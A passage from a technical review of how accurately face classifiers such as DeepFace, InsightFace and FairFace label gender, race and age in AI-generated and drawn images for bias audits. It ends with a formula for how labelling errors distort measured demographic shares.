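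The three classifiers also agreed closely with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 when labels always match and 0 when they match no more often than by chance, was 0.94 for both gender and race. The researchers treat this as independent support for the accuracy figures. But DeepFace and FairFace were trained on the same photographs for race, so CLIP's agreement with them is more informative than their agreement with each other.

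In a rough comparison, DeepFace's race model labelled 68% of held-out FairFace photographs and 88% of the FLUX portraits correctly, using the same six categories. The portraits are cleaner than the photographs, which vary in pose, lighting and sharpness. The generator may also exaggerate features associated with the race named in the prompt. An audit has to count faces from prompts that name no race, and these could be more ambiguous. The prompt's tone can also affect accuracy. Doh and colleagues found many more gender errors on women's faces when the prompt included negative traits.

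### Comparisons with human labels

Human labels avoid the problem of a generator that ignores its prompt. Lyu and colleagues used them to compare seven ways of measuring gender bias on the same 6,000 images. The seven were CLIP, two CLIP variants that discard uncertain images, the visual question-answering model BLIP-2, the commercial service Face++, and the classifiers MiVOLO and FairFace. The images came from neutral prompts about 40 professions, 30 personality traits and a range of activities, objects and places, so they resemble the images examined in audits more closely than portraits of a specified gender and race do.

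The two trained annotators first worked independently and then settled their differences. Their initial agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 (a measure that allows for chance agreement). They still disagreed sometimes, which limits how closely any classifier can be expected to match them.

Earlier researchers had reported that CLIP agreed with people on up to 98% of images, and Lyu and colleagues found it the most accurate of the tools at classifying gender. Yet the bias score calculated from CLIP's labels was seven times further from the human-based score than the score from FairFace's labels. The difference comes from the 12.48% of images that the annotators could not classify. FairFace looks for a face first and skips many of these images, while CLIP processes the whole image and assigns a gender even when nobody is in it.

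Suppose 60% of the readable images show men and CLIP labels every readable image correctly. If it also labels 90% of the unreadable images as male, its measured share of men will be nearly 64%. High accuracy on clear faces doesn't prevent this error in an audit. This is why Lyu and colleagues' tool checks for a single clear face before CLIP labels the image. It caught 16% more of the unreadable images than FairFace's detection step did.

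*Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* includes a less direct check on FairFace. Its method changes the apparent gender and race of each person in a group separately. The method raised FLUX.1's score from 0.52 to 0.79 on a 0-to-1 diversity measure based on FairFace's labels. In 65 completed sessions, people compared the method's pictures with those from the unmodified generators and four other methods, and chose the method's pictures as more diverse 88% to 91% of the time. These judgements support the direction of the change that FairFace measured, but they can't confirm its size because nobody labelled the individual faces.

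The most useful human comparison for race comes from Wei and colleagues, who had 19 raters each give a first impression of the race of 300 generated faces, 50 for each of six groups, without seeing the prompts. Even for White faces, one of the three groups they recognised well, the raters chose another label about one time in nine. A classifier that labels faces as people do would therefore also score below 100% on this group.

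The raters often confused Indian, Latino and Middle Eastern faces. They called Middle Eastern faces Indian more often than Middle Eastern, and divided Latino faces almost equally between Latino and Middle Eastern. Wei and colleagues then measured how well FairFace separates the groups internally, where it represents each face as a point in a numerical space. They divided the distance between the centres of two groups by the typical spread within them. The result was between 5.96 and 7.02 for pairs among White, Black and Asian faces, but only 0.11 to 0.48 for pairs among Indian, Latino and Middle Eastern faces, so these last three groups overlap almost completely.

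Wei and colleagues argue that the overlap is not specific to FairFace. The raters' confusion supports this, but the distances can't, because they come from FairFace's own race model. If people can't reliably tell these groups apart in generated faces, a more accurate classifier won't produce a trustworthy count of them. Replacing the classifier would help more with gender, where people and the best classifiers agree on nearly every clear face.

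## Errors that differ by gender, race and expression

A classifier that labels 80% of faces correctly may spread its errors evenly across groups or make nearly all of them on one group. Doh and colleagues tested this for gender by running DeepFace, InsightFace and FairFace on 26,400 generated faces, half from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and half from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. They prompted both models for a front photo of an Asian, Black or White man or woman. Most prompts also described the person as attractive, intelligent, trustworthy, sociable, happy or the opposite of one of these, while neutral prompts named no trait. They generated 200 images per model for every combination of gender, race and trait, including neutral, and cropped them to the face so that clothes and backgrounds could not affect the labels.

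### Unhappy women labelled as men

On neutral images from Stable Diffusion 2.1, DeepFace labelled 99.6% of the men correctly but only 51.1% of the women. Its accuracy for women rose or fell depending on the trait in the prompt. The table gives the percentage of women labelled correctly in this generator's images.

| Prompt | DeepFace | InsightFace |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 51.1 | 62.2 or 80.9 |
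| Happy | 68.7 | 84.8 |
| Unhappy | 11.3 | 28.5 |
| Intelligent | 64.0 | 76.2 |
| Unintelligent | 18.5 | 32.8 |

Doh and colleagues' neutral figures for InsightFace disagree. Their summary gives 80.9%, but their separate figures for Asian, Black and White women average 62.2%. FairFace's results varied much less, from 91.3% for "unhappy" women to 100% for "attractive" ones.

DeepFace labelled the gender of at least 98.5% of men correctly for every trait and generator. This is weak evidence that it can tell men from women, because a classifier that always output "man" would label every man correctly. On equal numbers of "unhappy" women and men, DeepFace would be right about 55% of the time, barely better than guessing.

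On images from the newer generator, DeepFace's accuracy rose to 76.5% for neutral women and 65.0% for "unintelligent" women, but was still only 9.7% for "unhappy" women. InsightFace's accuracy for "unhappy" women fell to 12.3%. On the same images, FairFace correctly labelled every woman generated with a positive trait and 88.7% to 99.7% of those generated with a negative one.

Black women fared worst with DeepFace and InsightFace, even when the prompt named no trait. These are the percentages of neutral women labelled correctly:

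| Classifier and generator | Asian | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFace, 2.1 | 61.0 | 32.5 | 56.0 |
| DeepFace, 3.5 | 77.5 | 58.5 | 93.5 |
| InsightFace, 2.1 | 90.0 | 39.5 | 57.0 |
| InsightFace, 3.5 | 98.0 | 58.5 | 92.5 |
| FairFace, 2.1 | 100 | 95.5 | 95.0 |
| FairFace, 3.5 | 100 | 99.5 | 100 |

InsightFace correctly classified only two of 200 "unhappy" Black women (1.0%) in images from Stable Diffusion 3.5. On neutral images from the same generator, however, it did worse on men than on women among both Asian and White faces, mislabelling 17% of White men and 7.5% of White women. The overall seven-point gap in favour of men on these neutral images therefore comes entirely from Black faces.

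### Whether the generator drew women

Doh and colleagues scored the labels against the prompt, so they would have counted "man" as an error even when Stable Diffusion had drawn a man.

FairFace labelled 91.3% of the "unhappy" women from Stable Diffusion 2.1 as women. If FairFace is right about these faces, the generator failed to draw a woman in fewer than one case in ten. DeepFace labelled only 11.3% of the same faces as women, so the two classifiers must have disagreed on at least 80% of them. FairFace also labelled at least 98.9% of men correctly, so it was not simply labelling most faces as women.

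An earlier experiment also tested a classifier from outside this group. For *My Kind of Woman*, Doh and Karagianni (2024) used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to generate "attractive" and "unattractive" men and women of the same three races. They ran the 2,324 cropped faces through DeepFace, InsightFace and Amazon's commercial service Rekognition. They call their measure positive predictive value, but their formula gives per-group accuracy. Each cell shows the percentage of women labelled correctly, first for "attractive" and then for "unattractive" faces. The last row instead shows the share of "unattractive" women whom Rekognition judged to be 40 or older.

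| | Asian women | Black women | White women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rekognition | 100 / 75.8 | 100 / 99.5 | 100 / 91.6 |
| InsightFace | 96.4 / 70.6 | 75.8 / 55.6 | 84.7 / 62.1 |
| DeepFace | 72.8 / 17.0 | 53.1 / 14.1 | 76.7 / 32.5 |
| Aged 40 or older | 20 | 40 | 77 |

DeepFace labelled 86% of the "unattractive" Black women as men, while Rekognition did so for about 0.5%. Rekognition also identified every "unattractive" Black man correctly. It is therefore very unlikely that the generator drew men instead of these women by mistake. This is less clear for "unattractive" Asian women, because Rekognition labelled almost a quarter of them as men.

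The drop for "unattractive" women also appears in *When Algorithms Play Favorites* (2025), an earlier version of Doh and colleagues' experiment, where InsightFace was right for 94.6% of "attractive" women and 73.0% of "unattractive" women. Both figures are about ten points higher than Doh and Karagianni's averages for the same classifier and generator, but the drop is almost the same, at 22 points compared with their 23.

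None of these researchers asked people to label the faces, so it is not certain that viewers would see women. *What is Beautiful is Still Good* (2024) gives some guidance by comparing how people judged photographs of real faces before and after a beauty filter. The filter reduced mistakes about women's gender by only about one percentage point and made no significant difference for men. However, it presumably changed the faces much less than Stable Diffusion does when "attractive" is replaced with "unattractive" in the prompt.

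However, Bayet, Pascalis and colleagues (2015), in *Angry facial expressions bias gender categorization in children and adults*, found that an angry expression makes both children and adults more likely to categorise a face as male. Some viewers might therefore read some of the "unhappy" women as men too. Since audits measure perceived gender, "man" would not be a classifier error for those faces.

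### Age, make-up and exaggerated expressions

Doh and colleagues noticed that faces generated with negative traits tended to look older. The "unhappy" women from Stable Diffusion 3.5 also looked less groomed and wore no make-up. Any of these differences could lead a classifier to label a woman as a man.

Age alone does not explain the differences by race. In Doh and Karagianni's experiment, the "unattractive" White women looked the oldest, yet DeepFace labelled them more accurately than the other two groups. Its accuracy fell furthest for Asian women, by 56 points, though four-fifths of the "unattractive" Asian women looked under 40.

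Classifiers plausibly use make-up as a cue for gender because of the photographs they are trained on. *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* (2026) reports that, among the celebrity photographs in CelebA, the label "male" has a correlation of −0.79 with the label for lipstick and −0.67 with the label for heavy make-up. A model trained on such photographs can classify most of them correctly by treating lipstick as a sign of a woman, but it will then misclassify women who wear none.

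Doh and Karagianni used an attribute detector to look for make-up in their generated faces. It found lipstick on 91.5% of the "attractive" women and 16.2% of the "unattractive" ones. But the detector was trained on CelebA, so it may be less likely to detect lipstick on a face with features it associates with men, and the true difference could be smaller.

When Doh and Karagianni looked through the images themselves, they saw the same difference in most groups, most clearly among Asian women. Black women were an exception because the generator rarely drew them without make-up under either prompt, yet DeepFace's accuracy for them still fell by 39 points. Missing make-up may explain many of the errors on Asian women, but the errors on Black women must have another cause, perhaps age or expression. The average "attractive" face smiled or looked calm in every group, and the average "unattractive"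 one looked more severe.

Independent evidence also indicates that expression affects the cues to gender. *Which Facial Expressions Can Reveal Your Gender?* (Xia, 2018) tested gender classifiers on three-dimensional scans of real faces and found that they did better when the training and test faces had the same expression. The changes in face shape caused by a happy or disgusted expression predicted gender well, while those caused by sadness or surprise carried little information about it. A classifier trained on photographs in which most of the women are smiling could therefore have trouble with unhappy women, in both photographs and generated images.

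The effect of exaggeration is harder to assess. Doh and colleagues describe the "unhappy" faces as the most caricatured in their set. Stable Diffusion 2.1 exaggerated frowns and down-turned mouths, while Stable Diffusion 3.5 also changed age and grooming. DeepFace's accuracy for "unhappy" women was about equally low on both, even though Stable Diffusion 3.5 is the more realistic generator. Exaggeration also can't explain why DeepFace mislabelled almost half of the neutral women from Stable Diffusion 2.1.

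In *When Algorithms Play Favorites*, negative traits lowered InsightFace's accuracy for women but raised it slightly for men. The older, sterner or plainer faces seem to make these classifiers more likely to answer "man", which produces errors on women and correct answers on men. If the faces were simply harder to read, accuracy should have fallen for both. To find out which feature matters most, researchers would need to change one at a time, for example by adding lipstick to the same "unhappy" face.

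### How much of the gap already exists on photographs

DeepFace and InsightFace also make many gender errors on photographs. The table compares Wei and colleagues' measurements of their accuracy on the Chicago Face Database with Doh and colleagues' results on neutral generated images. The figures for generated faces are averages of the accuracies for women and men, so they are comparable with the Chicago figures if about half of the Chicago portraits show women.

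| Classifier | Chicago photographs | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFace | 81.5 | 75.4 | 88.3 |
| InsightFace | 86.7 | 75.3 or 84.2 | 86.4 |
| FairFace | 97.0 | 97.9 | 99.9 |

On neutral faces from Stable Diffusion 3.5, all three classifiers did about as well as on photographs, or better. With the older Stable Diffusion 2.1, DeepFace lost six points and InsightFace lost between two and eleven. Domain shift may therefore account for some of the errors on Stable Diffusion 2.1, but there is no sign that it added errors on neutral images from Stable Diffusion 3.5.

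DeepFace's errors on the Chicago photographs probably also fell mainly on women. Its overall accuracy was 81.5%, so if half of the people were women and it labelled every man correctly, it was right for 63% of the women. That is between its accuracies for women with neutral expressions from the two generators, 51.1% and 76.5%. Its accuracy for women in the photographs would be somewhat higher if it mislabelled some men, but it rarely does so on other sets.

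The estimated 63% is far below the 95.0% the model reached for women in its own held-out Wikipedia portraits. One reason for the drop may be that 70% of those portraits show men. If the training portraits had the same mix, the model would have learned to favor "man" when a face was unclear.

Studies of photographs also found low accuracy for Black women. *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020) describes an MIT Media Lab study which found that commercial gender classifiers were least accurate for dark-skinned women. Skin colour itself may not be the reason. *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018) found that IBM's Watson classifier was right for 92% of dark-skinned women with long hair but only 75% of those with short hair. Of the 33 women it mislabelled, 29 had short hair. According to *Gendered Differences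 in Face Recognition Accuracy* (2021), Balakrishnan and colleagues altered features of faces in images and found that errors depended on gender, hair length, age and facial hair but not on skin colour.

Hair can't be the whole explanation, because the researchers who tested Watson still found unequal accuracy after cropping their photographs to exclude all visible hair. Doh and colleagues' crops would also have removed much of the hair, which may have taken away a cue that helps classifiers recognise women. The tests on photographs used other classifiers, so they make it plausible that DeepFace and InsightFace are also worse on photographs of Black women, but can't show by how much.

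Changing a neutral prompt to "unhappy" lowered DeepFace's accuracy for women by 40 points on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and by 67 points on Stable Diffusion 3.5. The generator stayed the same within each comparison, so unnatural skin texture or other general differences from photographs can't be the main cause. The drop comes from the expression, age, grooming and exaggeration in the "unhappy" images. Photographs of real women who looked like this might cause a similar drop, except for the part due to exaggeration.

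This would be fairly easy to test. FACES, one of the photograph collections that Wei and colleagues used to check age labels, shows younger, middle-aged and older women and men with different facial expressions. Running the gender models of DeepFace and InsightFace on it would show how many sad or angry women they mislabel in photographs. Until someone runs this test, no one can say how much of the 67 points comes from domain shift and how much from a bias the classifiers already had.

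### FairFace under six emotions

Wei and colleagues' audit compares the people that generators produce for different emotions, so they tested whether FairFace's errors change with expression. For each of six emotions, they used all eight of their generators to make 4,000 faces with a specified gender, race and age group, then compared FairFace's labels with the prompts. FairFace correctly labelled between 97% and 100% of the women, depending on the emotion, and 100% of the men.

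Most of the apparent conflict between Wei and colleagues' results and those of Doh and colleagues comes from the classifier. Wei and colleagues tested only FairFace on faces generated with the six emotions. Among generated faces, they ran DeepFace and InsightFace only on those whose prompts named no emotion, so their results don't show how those two would label a sad or angry woman.

FairFace's accuracy still differs somewhat between the two studies, since it fell to 88.7% for one of the negative traits in Doh and colleagues' images from Stable Diffusion 3.5. The mix of generators can explain the difference. Wei and colleagues pooled images from eight generators, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 supplied only one-eighth of them. If FairFace was right for 88.7% of the women from that generator and for every woman from the other seven, the pooled figure would be 98.6%. A high pooled figure can therefore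 hide lower accuracy on one generator, so an auditor who studies a single generator should check the classifier on that generator's images.

The prompts differed too. Wei and colleagues asked for a "photorealistic portrait" and specified an age group, so the female faces in their test were spread evenly from children to people over 60. Doh and colleagues did not specify an age, and the generators tended to draw older women when the prompt included a negative trait.

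Comparing the same classifier's results for two prompts can remove some errors. Wei and colleagues' attractiveness scorer mislabelled 22.7% of women and 9.3% of men in a set of photographs, but they point out that such a bias cancels out in the comparison unless it changes with the prompt. FairFace's gender errors seem stable enough for this. DeepFace's are not, since it recognised 68.7% of "happy" women as women but only 11.3% of "unhappy" ones. An audit of emotions that used DeepFace could therefore report that a generator draws more men when the prompt asks for unhappy people, even if it drew as many women as it did for happy people.

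### Errors between racial groups

FairFace's weakness on Latino and Indian faces, which led Wei and colleagues to merge the two groups, also showed up first on photographs. Merging them corrected about 25 of the 739 labels for the Chicago portraits. If a third of those portraits showed Latino or Indian people, FairFace confused the two groups in about 10% of that third, compared with 22% of the generated Latino and Indian faces.

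FairFace therefore already confused the two groups on photographs, but may do so about twice as often on generated faces. The increase does not necessarily mean that FairFace is less accurate on generated faces, since some generators make the two groups look alike.

More surprisingly, in the test with six emotions, FairFace correctly labelled only 70% to 80% of the faces generated as White, compared with 90% of the Chicago portraits across four racial groups. Few of these errors probably involve Asian faces, which FairFace labelled as White at most 2% of the time. Wei and colleagues noticed that generated White and Latino faces sometimes look alike, so many of the mislabelled White faces were probably counted in their merged "Others" category.

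FairFace recognised 70% of White faces when the prompt said "happy", 72% when it said "angry" and 80% when it said "disgusted". These figures suggest that FairFace inflates the number of White faces for negative emotions, although Wei and colleagues take them as evidence that it does not. A classifier that recognises more of the White faces when they look disgusted will report a higher White share for disgust, even if the true share is the same.

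The effect is too small to overturn their finding. The measured White share rose by 32 percentage points, from 49.0% for neutral faces to 81.4% for disgusted ones, and a ten-point difference in accuracy can change the measured share by at most ten points. FairFace would have to be far less accurate on neutral White faces than on happy ones to explain that rise.

The 81.4% White share is hard to reconcile with the accuracy test. If FairFace recognises 80% of White faces, it should report a White share of only about 80% even when every face is White. Either it also labelled some non-White faces as White, or the audit's faces were easier to recognise as White than the test's. For example, the test included many children and teenagers, while the audit's disgusted faces were mostly adults.

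Small changes to a face also affect how people judge race. In *What is Beautiful is Still Good*, beauty filters reduced people's error rate by 4.2 percentage points for ethnicity and 0.6 points for gender. The study used photographs of real people, but generators often produce similarly polished faces, and race labels may be more sensitive to this polish than gender labels.

### Errors between age groups

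FairFace's age errors fell mostly between neighbouring groups on photographs too. Such errors can still be large, because Wei and colleagues' five groups (0–9, 10–19, 20–39, 40–59 and 60 or older) are wide. Labelling a 22-year-old as 40–59 counts as a neighbouring error, just as it does for a 38-year-old.

Wei and colleagues' test suggests that strong expressions rarely made FairFace mistake a young face for an older one, although a frown adds lines to a young face. When they combined everyone under 40 into one group, FairFace seldom confused young and middle-aged faces under any of the six emotions. Its most common error was labeling a middle-aged face as old.

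This matters for one of their largest results. With "angry" in the prompt, the share of faces aged 20–39 fell from 80.3% to 40.4%, and the share aged 40–59 rose from 7.5% to 53.8%. If FairFace labeled some middle-aged faces as the oldest group, the true rise was even larger. The test can't rule out a subtler problem, because its prompts specified an age. A generator may draw someone clearly young when asked for a "young" angry person, but draw a face that could be 35 or 45 when no age is given.

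## Cartoons, caricatures and stylised portraits

Most of the generated faces in these tests were meant to look like photographs. Generators also produce cartoons, watercolours and caricatures, and Gupta and Brown acknowledge that DeepFace's accuracy varies with image style. There is little direct evidence on generated drawings, so most of what researchers know comes from book illustrations, caricatures by human artists and photographs that software has turned into artwork.

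### Which cues a drawing changes

An artist can smooth away wrinkles, flatten the shading, enlarge the eyes or paint the skin blue, and these changes affect different attributes. Age estimates depend heavily on skin texture and facial proportions. A description from *FaceLLM* (2025), a multimodal model for describing faces, estimates that a boy is 3 to 9 years old because of his facial proportions and smooth skin. A cartoon adult with a large head and unlined skin has similar features. Shading shows the shape of the nose, brow and jaw, which helps distinguish men from women, but it also makes skin look lighter or darker. Viewers treat skin colour as a strong sign of race, although *Bias Amplification in Stable Diffusion's Representation of Stigma Through Skin Tones* (2025) notes that skin tones vary widely within racial groups and that no tone belongs to only one group.

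Rosin, Lai and colleagues (2020), in *NPRportrait 1.0*, measured how such changes affect human viewers. They chose 60 photographs in three sets of 20, ranging from plain frontal portraits to pictures with harsh lighting, odd expressions or partly covered faces. They asked 56 people to judge the gender, age group, ethnicity and attractiveness of everyone pictured. They then used eleven algorithms to turn each photograph into artwork, producing 660 images. Another 225 people each judged 30 of these images, so each image received about ten judgements.

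For gender and age, the error measures how far viewers' answers moved between the photograph and the artwork. For ethnicity, it is the sum of the changes in the share of viewers choosing each group. The table shows the errors averaged over the three sets. The scales differ, so only figures in the same column are comparable.

| Rendering | Gender | Age | Ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural style transfer | 2.3 | 10.4 | 18.1 |
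| Artistic sketch | 3.0 | 9.3 | 17.5 |
| Julian Opie style | 2.3 | 6.7 | 16.5 |
| Puppet style | 0.8 | 6.1 | 14.5 |
| APDrawingGAN (pen drawing) | 1.2 | 6.9 | 13.7 |
| Hedcut (dots and hatching) | 1.2 | 5.4 | 9.1 |
| XDoG (high-contrast filter) | 0.9 | 5.1 | 8.9 |
| Pebble mosaic | 1.1 | 5.3 | 8.2 |
| Engraving | 0.7 | 4.3 | 6.9 |
| Watercolour | 0.7 | 4.5 | 5.9 |
| Oil painting | 0.7 | 3.7 | 5.6 |

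Some error would appear even if a rendering changed nothing, because different people judged the photographs and the artwork. The largest errors come from styles that distort or greatly simplify the face. Colour seems to matter less. The engravings use only black and white lines, yet they changed viewers' answers about ethnicity only slightly more than the watercolours and oil paintings did. DeepFace may depend on colour more than people do, given the trouble with greyscale images that Yamani and Baslyman reported.

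Styles also shifted the answers in particular directions. The Julian Opie style, which uses flat colours and simple lines, made people look more masculine and a little younger. Neural style transfer, which copies the texture of a reference artwork, made them look older, less attractive and slightly more feminine. The two line-drawing algorithms, artistic sketch and APDrawingGAN, added more years to people's apparent age when the photograph was more complex, probably because they drew more stray lines.

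### When viewers' answers change

Rosin and colleagues used viewers' judgements of the photographs as their reference. For an audit of perceived attributes, judgements of the artwork matter more, and these can conflict with judgements of the photographs. After neural style transfer, most viewers judged three of the men in the hardest set to be women. In the puppet style, between 44% and 88% of viewers called five people from the same set Black, although viewers had clearly judged them to be white in the photographs. Dim lighting in the photographs had led the algorithm to shade their faces dark. These percentages are rough because each picture received only about ten judgements. The three gender reversals are unlikely to be due to chance, though, because viewers almost never disagreed about gender in the photographs.

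A classifier that labels one of these puppet portraits "Black" may agree with most viewers even if the person photographed is not Black. This is a problem for anyone who builds a test set of drawings by restyling labelled photographs and keeping the labels. If a researcher did this with the hardest 20 photographs and neural style transfer, a gender classifier that agreed with most viewers on every portrait would score at most 85%, because the labels for three portraits would no longer match what most viewers see. Keeping the labels is safer with oil paintings or engravings, which changed viewers' answers about gender much less.

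Even a gentle style can change how people judge a face. One freckled person's attractiveness score rose from −0.385 to 0.800, on a scale from −1 to 1, after the watercolour algorithm removed the freckles. Many of those who rated this face were East Asian, and Rosin and colleagues note that some Asian cultures consider freckles unsightly. The reference label can therefore depend on the viewers as well as the style.

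### FairFace on children's books

In *Measuring Representation of Race, Gender, and Age in Children’s Books*, Szasz, Harrison and colleagues report the most direct test of a photo-trained classifier on drawings. They ran FairFace on 280 faces from award-winning books and compared its labels with those of three research assistants, who could also answer "unsure". For comparison, they trained one model on photographs from the UTKFace collection and another on 700 faces from the books. The table gives the percentage of labels that matched the assistants' most common answer. The last column shows how closely the assistants agreed with one another, corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement.

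| Attribute | FairFace | UTKFace model | Book-face model | Human agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 66.8 | 65.2 | 53.6 | 0.75 |
| Race, four groups | 40.5 | 44.4 | 54.3 | 0.60 |
| Age, five groups | 56.5 | 29.4 | 59.3 | 0.52 |
| Age, child or adult | 73.4 | 66.1 | 71.8 | 0.66 |

FairFace made almost no gender errors on Wei and colleagues' photorealistic faces, but it matched the assistants' gender labels for only two-thirds of the book faces. About 22% of the 980 faces the assistants labelled came from photographs, which should be easier for FairFace. But the assistants were unsure about the gender of 14%, and FairFace has no "unsure" option.

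Suppose the 280 test faces had the same mix, all the "unsure" faces were drawings, and FairFace was right for 94% of the photographs, which is its accuracy on its own test photographs according to Szasz and colleagues. FairFace would then have correctly labelled about 57% of the drawn faces with a recognisable gender if the researchers left out the "unsure" faces, and 72% if they counted them as errors. Guessing would get about 50%.

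The race result is worse. White was the most common label in the full set, given to 38% of all faces and 46% of those whose race the assistants could name. A model that labelled every face White would have done about as well as FairFace, which scored 40.5%.

Training on drawn faces improved race accuracy by 14 percentage points over FairFace but lowered gender accuracy by 13. With 280 test faces, each figure has a margin of error of about six points, so both differences are probably real. Szasz and colleagues attribute their model's weaknesses to its small, unbalanced training set. Drawings are useful for training, but 700 were not enough to replace the far larger collections of photographs used to train the other two models.

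*What We Teach About Race and Gender* (Adukia, Eble and colleagues), a larger study of children's books by an overlapping team, used the UTKFace model. Its appendix reports 90.6% precision (the share of the model's labels that were right) and 89.0% recall (the share of true labels it found) on held-out photographs. On the book faces, the same model got race right less than half the time. Adukia and colleagues argue that errors should be similar across the book collections they compare, but this holds only if those collections use similar drawing styles.

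Adukia and colleagues also measured skin colour directly, which doesn't require a race label. Their software first separated greyscale faces from coloured ones. It then classed a colour as human skin if its red value was at least as high as its green value and its green value at least as high as its blue value, which excludes blue and green characters. Each step agreed with hand labels for about 82% to 83% of faces. The software could isolate usable skin on only 81% of the more than 54,000 faces it detected. Human labels are not a perfect reference either, as they observed that their labellers' own identities influenced how they classified race.

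### Caricatures and the WebCariA benchmark

A caricature exaggerates whatever is unusual about one person. *A Survey on Heterogeneous Face Recognition* (2014) describes this geometrically, as moving a face further away from the average. If m is the average face and x a person's face, the caricature is

c = m + k(x − m), with k greater than 1.

A nose slightly longer than average becomes much longer, while an average mouth stays as it is.

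*Unsupervised Domain Attention Adaptation Network for Caricature Attribute Recognition* (Ji, He and colleagues, 2020) introduced WebCariA, a benchmark of 6,024 caricatures and 5,974 photographs of 252 people. The images are labelled for fifty attributes, such as a big nose, a hooked nose or baldness. Annotators labelled each image more than three times, and the final label was decided by vote.

Ji and colleagues trained a network on the photographs and tested it on the caricatures. They compared it with a network trained on labelled caricatures and with several forms of domain adaptation, including their own method, DAAN. The domain adaptation methods used labelled photographs and unlabelled caricatures to make a classifier work on both.

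| Training | Accuracy | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 80.5 | 67.7 |
| Photographs only, attributes grouped | 80.5 | 69.2 |
| Adaptation with DANN | 77.8 | 66.0 |
| Adaptation with MCD | 79.7 | 69.2 |
| Adaptation with DAN | 81.0 | 69.2 |
| Adaptation with DTA | 81.0 | 69.4 |
| Adaptation with DAAN, attributes grouped | 82.4 | 72.2 |
| Labelled caricatures | 84.7 | 73.6 |
| Labelled caricatures, attributes grouped | 85.3 | 76.0 |

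The F1 score combines precision and recall, and it is more informative than accuracy here because many attributes are rare. If one face in ten has a hooked nose, a classifier that never reports one is 90% accurate but has an F1 score of zero. "Grouped" means the network picks one label from a set of mutually exclusive ones, such as young, middle-aged and old.

The older adaptation methods barely helped. DANN trains the classifier's internal features so that a second network can't use them to distinguish photographs from caricatures. It did worse than training on photographs alone, which suggests that making the features of the two kinds of image similar can also erase details that the labels depend on.

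DAAN reduces the gap in four steps:

1. An image translator redraws each photograph as a caricature and each caricature as a photograph. It doesn't need matching pictures of the same person.
2. The network trains on the labelled photographs and on their redrawn versions, which keep the same labels. The real caricatures have no labels, so the training instead penalises any difference between the network's predictions for a caricature and for its photographic version.
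3. An additional network tries to distinguish the features of real caricatures from those of photographs redrawn as caricatures, and the classifier learns features that defeat it. Another does the same for real and redrawn photographs. Both comparisons are easier than a direct comparison of photographs with caricatures, because the styles already match.
4. The same kind of contest aligns the attention maps, which show the parts of the image that support each attribute. The map for attribute i is Aᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼFⱼ, where Fⱼ is one of the network's feature maps and wᵢⱼ is its weight in predicting that attribute. For a hooked nose, the map should be strongest around the nose. Aligning these maps keeps the training focused on the small region that matters.

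Label consistency alone gave an F1 score of 70.4, feature alignment 70.9 and attention alignment 71.1. Combining all three gave 72.2, which closes about two-fifths of the gap between training on photographs and training on thousands of labelled caricatures, with grouped attributes in each case.

DAAN assumes that redrawing a face leaves its attributes unchanged, but Rosin and colleagues' results show that this can be wrong for gender and ethnicity. *Weakly-supervised Caricature Face Parsing through Domain Adaptation* (2019) made a similar assumption in labelling the parts of a face. It changed the shape of photographs and then their texture, and reused the original labels. The assumption is safer for that task, because an exaggerated nose can still be labelled as a nose even if a man's face no longer looks male.

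Ji and colleagues list square faces and hooked noses among the attributes that are hard to recognise, with F1 scores below 60. The drawing style may not be the only reason. Rosin and colleagues dropped face shape from their benchmark because people could not judge it reliably even in photographs.

Estimating how much accuracy falls from photographs to caricatures also requires a result on photographs. In *StyleCariGAN*, Jang, Ju and colleagues (2021) trained separate WebCariA classifiers for the two kinds of image, reaching 85% on photographs and 82% on caricatures. Ji and colleagues' photo-trained network reached 80.5% on caricatures, 4.5 points below that photograph figure. However, their caricature-trained network did almost three points better than Jang and colleagues' equivalent, so the drop for a single network might be closer to seven points.

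Even seven points is much less than FairFace appears to lose on children's books, but the tasks differ. The WebCariA labels mostly describe individual features, and caricature exaggerates the distinctive ones, whereas cartoon styles often give every character similar eyes, noses and skin. Results on hand-drawn caricatures may therefore understate the errors an auditor would face with generated cartoons.

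### Animation and anime

Two recent studies of drawn characters did not use photo-trained classifiers to determine gender. In *Measuring Gender Representation in Animated Films*, Bamman, Cooper and colleagues (2026) took the gender of characters in 224 films from their voice actors and from the pronouns on fan websites. They needed both sources because some characters differ in gender from their actors, such as Bart Simpson, a boy voiced by a woman. A generated cartoon character usually has no actor or fan page, so an auditor has only the picture and the prompt.

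Their tests also show that features learned from photographs can transfer poorly to animation. Face detectors trained only on photographs did about half as well as those trained on cartoons. An InsightFace model that recognises individuals matched a face to the right character only 22% of the time. Further training on cartoons raised this to 45%, and a slightly wider crop, which can include hair and some clothing, raised it to 51%. The model was tested on identity rather than gender, but a tight crop could also hurt gender labels by leaving out hair and clothing.

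In *From Pixels to Personas*, Liu, Pei and Zhu (2026) labelled the gender of 126,347 character portraits with Camie Tagger, a model trained on more than 7 million anime images. The labels were "male", "female" and "other", the last for non-binary or non-humanoid characters. Camie Tagger is a more natural choice than FairFace for auditing generated anime, though it may not work as well on a generator's imitations as on drawn anime.

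Race is harder to label in anime, regardless of the training data. Liu and colleagues cite the argument that many anime characters are *mukokuseki*, or "stateless", because they look like abstract human figures rather than Japanese people. FairFace would still assign such a character to one of its seven race groups, even if viewers could not agree on one.

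## How labelling errors distort a fairness score, and how to correct it

When there are only two groups, an auditor who knows the classifier's accuracy for each can calculate how much its errors distort the count, then correct the count.

### From the true share to the measured share

Suppose an audit counts women. Let α0 be the classifier's accuracy for women and α1 its accuracy for men, the reverse of the numbering in the DeepFace example above. A generated face can end up with the label "woman" in two ways. The generator may draw a woman, with probability p*, whom the classifier recognises with probability α0. Or it may draw a man, with probability 1 − p*, whom the classifier mislabels with probability 1 − α1. Adding the two branches gives the measured share:

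p̂ = p*α0 + (1 − p*)(1 − α1).

Subtracting p* gives the error:

p̂ − p* = (1 − p*)(1 − α1) − p*(1 − α0).

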